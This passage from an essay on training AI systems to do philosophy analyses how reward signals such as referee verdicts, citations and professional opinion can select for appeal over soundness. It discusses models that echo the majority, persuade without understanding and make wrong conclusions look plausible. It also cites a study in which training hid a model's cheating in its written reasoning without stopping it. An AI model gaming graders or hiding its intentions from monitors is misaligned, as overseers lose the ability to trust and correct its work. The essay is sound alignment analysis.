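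Cooper and colleagues raise a related worry about using models to judge philosophical arguments. A more capable model could have worse judgment if its developers had trained it harder to please users, and safety training might make it less likely to challenge widely accepted ideas. Their tests could miss the second problem, because a model would not have lost points for failing to challenge ideas that the main rater also accepted.

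## What training on each signal would reward in philosophy

In the experiments with known answers, training raised approval without making the answers correct more often. We can't check an essay about free will this way, so we mostly have to infer what training on the profession's four signals would reward. We start with the arithmetic of choosing papers by a score only weakly related to their quality.

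### Picking the best of a hundred

Suppose an AI system writes 100 philosophy papers and its developer keeps the one with the highest score. The score has a correlation of 0.3 with quality. This is about what we found earlier for a single referee, if whatever referees' scores have in common is only moderately related to soundness. The rest of the score reflects appeal that has nothing to do with quality, such as a confident tone. Let quality Q and appeal A be independent and normally distributed (bell-shaped), each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1. Then

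score = 0.3 × Q + 0.954 × A,

where the weights give the score a standard deviation of 1 as well.

The highest of 100 scores will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. The winning paper's expected quality is therefore 0.3 × 2.5 ≈ 0.75 standard deviations above average, and its expected appeal is 0.954 × 2.5 ≈ 2.4 above. A developer who could pick directly by quality would expect a paper about 2.5 standard deviations above average in quality.

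So a weak score is still useful, and the top-scoring paper is better than the average paper about 78% of the time. But it will seem much better than it is to any reader who is swayed by the same features that raise the score. Choosing from 10,000 papers raises the gains to about 1.2 in quality and 3.7 in appeal, in the same ratio as before.

The calculation also assumes that papers vary as much in appeal as in quality. This may be wrong for an AI system, which can probably change its tone more easily than it can find a sound argument. If its papers varied three times as much in appeal and no more in quality, the same scoring rule would correlate with quality at only about 0.10, and the highest-scoring of 100 papers would gain 0.26.

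Appeal may also have a heavier tail than a normal distribution, so that extreme values are more common. Suppose one paper in 1,000 uses a trick that adds 10 to its score, whatever its quality. Among 100 papers there usually isn't one, so the winner's expected quality only falls from 0.75 to about 0.68. Among 10,000 papers there are about ten, and one of them wins, so the larger search lowers expected quality to about 0.45. A much larger search would include enough papers with the trick to choose the better ones among them, unless it also included rarer tricks that add even more. If larger searches always turn up such tricks, the winner's expected quality falls back towards average. A heavier tail in quality would have the opposite effect, because very high scores would more often come from exceptionally good papers. It is hard to say which tail is heavier in philosophy.

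### The cheapest way to score well

Many philosophy editors rarely accept a paper that has received a negative report, so authors have an incentive to give referees little to object to. A system trained on referees' verdicts would probably learn to defend a small claim in a debate the referees already know, answer the obvious objections in advance and cite anyone who might referee the paper. The survey of editors is evidence for the incentive, but we are inferring that cautious and familiar papers do better.

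Referees also reward clear writing, command of the literature and arguments without obvious mistakes, which are real merits. Researchers could test how much of the reward depends on the argument by writing two equally polished versions of each paper and breaking a step of the argument in one of them. If the reward model gives both versions about the same score, its scores don't depend on whether the argument works. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments to see whether people who miss them unaided can find them with an AI's help. Both tests cover only mistakes that the researchers can recognise.

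There is better evidence that AI systems can win people over through skill in persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, report that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This skill doesn't seem to require much understanding. According to *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026), language models could sway both opponents and the audience in a debate, but couldn't show that they understood how good an argument was or whether a claim had supporting premises. People who knew or suspected they were dealing with an AI were more critical. Philosophy referees are a tougher audience, but anonymous review would remove that reason for caution.

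Human authors have at most a few dozen peer-review verdicts to learn from. A system trained on thousands could therefore make publication weaker evidence of good reasoning.

Training on survival of objections would reward theses that claim less. Suppose critics test a theory on 20 cases, and each of its verdicts has an independent 95% chance of matching theirs. The theory survives all 20 cases about 36% of the time. If its author hedges until it gives verdicts on only five of them, it survives about 77% of the time, although it is no more accurate on those five. A vague enough thesis can survive any objection. Someone who says that knowledge is true belief with a suitable connection to the facts can answer each counterexample by deciding afterward that the connection in it wasn't suitable.

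We are inferring that training would produce this kind of hedging. The Counterexample Game provides evidence of a different trick. The models kept adding clauses to their definitions, and fewer objections succeeded even though the definitions' accuracy ratings had stopped rising. The real skill that survival rewards is precision, because an author can sometimes save a good theory by working out exactly what it claims. To tell precision from vagueness, we could ask several people who have never spoken to the author what the thesis implies about new cases. If it is precise, they should mostly agree. A developer could also give credit for the number of cases a thesis decides, though this might encourage long lists of special cases.

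A system rewarded for citations would probably make provocative claims about popular topics, since citations from critics count too. Some evidence supports the part about popular topics, because the model trained to predict citations based its predictions partly on how long a topic was likely to stay in demand, but it learned this mostly from physics papers. The part about provocation is a guess based on how often philosophers cite claims they reject.

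Philosophers also cite work because they can use it. A new distinction may help in debates its author never thought about, which is a merit even if the paper's main conclusion is false. One would have to read the citing papers to see whether they use the idea or only argue against it.

Citations in philosophy also arrive too slowly to train on. A developer would have to reward *predicted* citations, which adds a second weak link. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with actual citations, actual citations have a correlation of 0.3 with quality, and the errors in the predictions are unrelated to quality, then the reward's correlation with quality is

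0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

The paper ranked best out of 100 would then be about 0.45 standard deviations above average in quality, compared with 0.75 if the developer could wait for the real citations.

The easiest way to match professional opinion is to look it up. On the survey questions with two listed answers, a system that always gave the more popular answer would agree with about two-thirds of the philosophers who took a side, without considering any arguments. Rewarding it for predicting shifts in opinion would be harder to exploit, but the shifts between the two surveys were too small to teach it much. The evidence of sycophancy makes it plausible that a model would learn to echo the majority, though those tests measured agreement with one user, not with a profession.

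A system that echoes the majority also rejects some views that philosophers worked hard to rule out. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, counts the falsity of logical positivism among the things philosophers now know. (Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought.) A student who accepts this from the start avoids a lot of wasted effort, even if she couldn't have refuted positivism herself.

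One test would be to train a model only on text from before 1963 and see whether it finds a counterexample to the traditional analysis of knowledge. Carlsmith mentions training on data up to an earlier date as an expensive way to test forecasting, and the same method should work here. A model that only echoes opinion would defend the analysis, as most philosophers of the time presumably would have. Finding something like a Gettier case would show real skill, although it wouldn't prove that the later majority was right.

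Training on opinion also penalises any true conclusion that most philosophers would find absurd. Adelstein and Fin Moorhouse discuss a version of this problem on Forethought's podcast. They worry that if people select against moral conclusions that seem weird to them, they could lock in something mediocre.

### Grading arguments, and the mistakes graders miss

Graders can avoid rewarding the majority view by grading arguments instead of conclusions, as in the dataset of rated critiques. This might work because, according to Carlsmith, people in analytic philosophy agree reasonably well about which work is good and which objections are forceful, even when they disagree about the big questions. He still considers the remaining disagreement a reason for pessimism, and the studies of refereeing in other fields suggest that he may be overestimating the agreement.

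A related proposal, "Epistemic Virtue Evals" by Ben, a writer on the forum LessWrong, would test whether an AI system's general habits of reasoning are those we would want in a trusted adviser. For example, a test might check whether the system mentions evidence against its own view when nobody asks.

Grades for arguments can still depend on what the grader believes. To check this, utilitarians and their opponents could grade the same objections to utilitarianism. If the grades differ by camp, a system trained on one camp's grades would again learn which conclusions its graders like. Similar grades from both camps would be encouraging, but the camps may share other mistakes.

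In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why such shared mistakes matter so much in training. They write about AI systems that do research on AI safety, but much of their argument applies to philosophy. They distinguish tasks that merely lack clear criteria from tasks where human judgment is also systematically wrong. Nobody can say exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but people are very good at recognizing one, so their judgments are good training data. People are much worse at judging whether a body of research supports its conclusion. If developers train AI systems on reviewers' approval of such research, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

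Suppose an AI system makes 100 mistakes, 50 obvious and 50 subtle. Reviewers catch the obvious ones 90% of the time and the subtle ones 10% of the time, and training removes mistakes in proportion to how often reviewers catch them.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious mistakes | 50 | 5 |
| Subtle mistakes | 50 | 45 |
| Mistakes reviewers catch | 50 | 9 |
| Mistakes reviewers miss | 50 | 41 |

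The reviewers now find less than a fifth as many mistakes, but a reader who relies on their approval is exposed to almost as many as before. The reviewers may conclude from the drop that the system has become very reliable. In philosophy, the obvious mistakes would include contradictions and misquotations, and the subtle ones might be false premises that nearly everyone finds intuitive.

Bowkis and colleagues add that an AI's mistakes may not resemble human ones, so reviewers may not know where to look. The AI's papers are also likely to share mistakes, because the same model wrote them. Ten papers that defend a conclusion in different ways could all depend on the same unnoticed assumption, so a reader who treated them as ten independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident.

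One possible remedy is to divide a hard question into parts that people can judge more easily. In a debate about whether the mind is physical, for example, a grader might only have to decide whether one step follows. Bowkis and colleagues think this helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. But some parts will still need a judgment on which experts disagree, and somebody has to combine the answers while allowing for the assumptions those answers share.

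### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog hopes to improve the graders. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), he argues that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think carefully about moral philosophy, so he needs a way to make AIs good at it.

 

His premise is that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. He says it is easier to see that Derek Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to do it at his level. If so, philosophers could grade AI systems and train one that is somewhat better than they are. That system would grade the next, better one, and so on up the ladder. Graders at every level would assess how well a system reasons, not whether they agree with it, although they would still treat a sufficiently wrong answer, such as that the Earth is flat, as a sign of bad reasoning. Developers could also build several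 ladders and trust the answers on which they converge.

Suppose each step picks the best of 100 candidates by a score that correlates 0.3 with quality, and the next candidates vary around the winner. After ten steps, quality has risen by about 7.5 standard deviations and appeal unrelated to quality by about 24. This could still be a great success if better philosophers are also better graders and the correlation rises along the way. But if each grader overrates the same kind of argument as its predecessor, the final systems will be good at philosophy but will seem better than they are.

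Convergence between ladders is also weaker evidence than it seems. If they all begin with the same philosophers and training text, they could converge on a mistake they shared from the start. In the jury calculations, a large majority added little evidence when its members shared an influence.

Bentham's Bulldog admits that the plan might fail. The ideal Kantian may be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian, in which case grading for competence would never decide between them. Graders might also be unable to recognise better work past a certain level. He sees perhaps a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks that even if AIs fell short, they would likely get closer than humans.

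A commenter on the essay at Forethought says it is not at all obvious that people are better at recognising good philosophy than at doing it. Moorhouse is sceptical that AI systems can evaluate their successors as well as the plan requires. The example of Parfit is weak evidence that people can recognise good philosophy, because most readers already know his reputation.

We could test the ladder on a subject with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues recommend experiments on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't. For example, people who know little mathematics could train the first system by grading its proofs, written in ordinary prose, and each trained system could then grade the next. A proof assistant or an expert would check the proofs at the top of the ladder, without influencing the training. It would be a bad sign for philosophy if the graders' approval rose much faster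 than the share of correct proofs. Success would be more ambiguous, since mathematicians don't have to judge disputed premises.

### Plausibility as a test instead of a target

Wei Dai, who often writes about whether AI will be competent at philosophy, objects to rewarding AI systems for answers that people find convincing. In the comments on *The Cognitive-Theoretic Model of the Universe*, a LessWrong post, one reader imagined having to evaluate elaborate philosophical theories from a superintelligent AI, and another remarked that luckily we can train AIs to give answers that sound plausible to us. Wei Dai replied that such training would make it even harder to tell whether the AI was any good at philosophy. He pointed out that people who start out confused can come to find incompatible philosophies highly plausible, depending on the path they take, as analytic and continental philosophers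 have.

He would prefer to train the AI without aiming directly at plausibility, and to have an independent reason to expect it to be competent. People would then use plausibility only to detect errors. Suppose 40 of an AI's 100 conclusions are wrong, and readers find 20 of the wrong ones and six of the right ones implausible. If they discard those, 20 of the remaining 74 are wrong, or 27%. Now suppose the developer trains the system to satisfy these readers, and it learns to make its wrong conclusions sound as plausible as its right ones. Readers then discard four wrong conclusions and six right ones, which leaves 36 wrong out of 90, or 40%, the same share as if nobody had checked.

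A test can still act partly as a training target. A developer who retrains the system every time it fails, until it passes, is also selecting for plausibility. But this involves perhaps a few dozen attempts, far fewer than in a training run, so the test should lose its value much more slowly.

The other reader answered that all thinking, including a person's own, involves selecting ideas by how good they seem. This is a fair point, so we can't avoid relying on plausibility altogether. But the same reader acknowledged that a person judging her own ideas is about as capable as the person who produced them. A philosopher judging the work of a much more capable AI doesn't have that advantage.

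Wei Dai also worries that progress might be only apparent. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares philosophy with the hands in AI-generated pictures, which at the time often had four or six fingers. Everyone could see that the hands were wrong, and developers could collect more photographs. Neither is true of philosophy, so people might start to trust a system that had improved less than it seemed to. In the discussion there, Dai suggests training a model purely to persuade, seeing how this changes its internal numbers, and subtracting the change from another model, in the hope of removing persuasion that isn't valid reasoning. But clear explanations also persuade, so the subtraction might remove some of those too.

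### Choosing a method by its record elsewhere

A plan by the researcher Carl Shulman, as Bentham's Bulldog describes it, comes closer to meeting Wei Dai's conditions. Developers would train several very capable AIs to follow different "epistemic constitutions" (general rules for forming beliefs). One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases and another to broad principles, or one might value simplicity more and another a close fit to the data. Developers would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask the best performer the philosophical questions or combine the answers of the top few.

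The same arithmetic applies here, but the unrelated part of the score is less harmful. Suppose there are ten methods, and success on checkable questions has a correlation of 0.5 with success in philosophy. The method that does best on checkable questions will score, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on them, so it should be about 0.77 standard deviations better than average at philosophy. The rest of its advantage is skill at things like physics, which doesn't particularly help it make bad philosophy look good.

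Nobody knows how strongly skill in fields like physics correlates with skill in philosophy, though, and the correlation could be close to zero. Two AIs might be equally good at physics but disagree about whether to push a man off a footbridge. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that ethics may require the right starting intuitions as well as the right rules of reasoning. A preference for simple theories could also work very well in physics but lead an AI to a simple moral theory that is false. Bowkis and colleagues note that, in general, we can't measure how well a skill carries over to a task if we can't evaluate performance on that task.

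A commenter at Forethought argues that we needn't rely only on past success, and can also ask whether an AI's philosophical norms seem plausible in themselves. Another participant would add philosophical questions whose answers we are confident about. The first commenter replied that this doesn't settle how we decide which answers are right. The list would probably include views that nearly all philosophers accept, so professional opinion would again be part of the score.

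Bentham's Bulldog argues that success can carry over because people already know things they can't verify, such as that stars continue to exist after they leave the visible universe. Another commenter objects that we know this through physics, because well-tested laws imply it and nothing in them makes our position special. The objection seems right about stars, so the example gives no reason to expect success on questions where tested theories imply nothing either way, though the objection doesn't show that nobody has philosophical knowledge.

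### Examining the process as well as the paper

Carlsmith would train AIs on examples of reasoning by top human experts. He is more interested in how people apply a concept to a new case when real life requires it than in the theoretical arguments of most academic papers. Experts would also evaluate philosophy they couldn't have written themselves, using AI to extend their judgment further. Researchers would examine how the AI reaches its conclusions and how its reasoning changes on unfamiliar questions.

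Training on expert examples alone would reward imitation. A system can copy how a good philosopher writes without copying what makes her good, and it will copy her mistakes too. Expert evaluation adds a check on new work, but it has the weaknesses of refereeing and of the first step on the ladder. Much therefore depends on what researchers can learn from the process.

Carlsmith illustrates the value of this with a police investigator who hears a suspect's alibi. A detailed, consistent story is evidence of innocence partly because most people couldn't invent one. If the suspect were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a referee can usually assume that a person who wrote a careful paper was trying to get things right, but would need some other reason to assume this about an AI.

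If experts can judge questions at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, researchers can train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. Good results would be some evidence about how it would do on level 3. Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings to try to find out what it is optimizing for. If it was predicting which answer its graders would like, they would have reason to distrust a paper it wrote, however good the argument seemed.

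Even perfect knowledge of an AI's motives wouldn't show that its conclusions were true. Most philosophers presumably try to get things right, and they still disagree. Examining a system's reasoning can reveal that it ignored an objection or chose its conclusion first, but a false premise that it sincerely finds obvious will look the same as a true one.

Moral realists and anti-realists have reason to prefer different training proposals. If a moral question has an answer that doesn't depend on us, expert examples could teach an AI our mistakes, and a method with a good record in other fields might avoid some of them. If the right answer is whatever we would endorse on reflection, there is less reason to expect the best method in physics to find it. Examples of how people extend their own concepts would then be more valuable, because they would show the AI the standard it has to meet.

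Process checks also become less useful if they are part of the reward. Carlsmith cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, in which training a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning hid its cheating but didn't stop it. Developers would therefore have to keep some of these checks out of training, as Wei Dai recommends for plausibility, which would mean giving up a direct way to improve the system.
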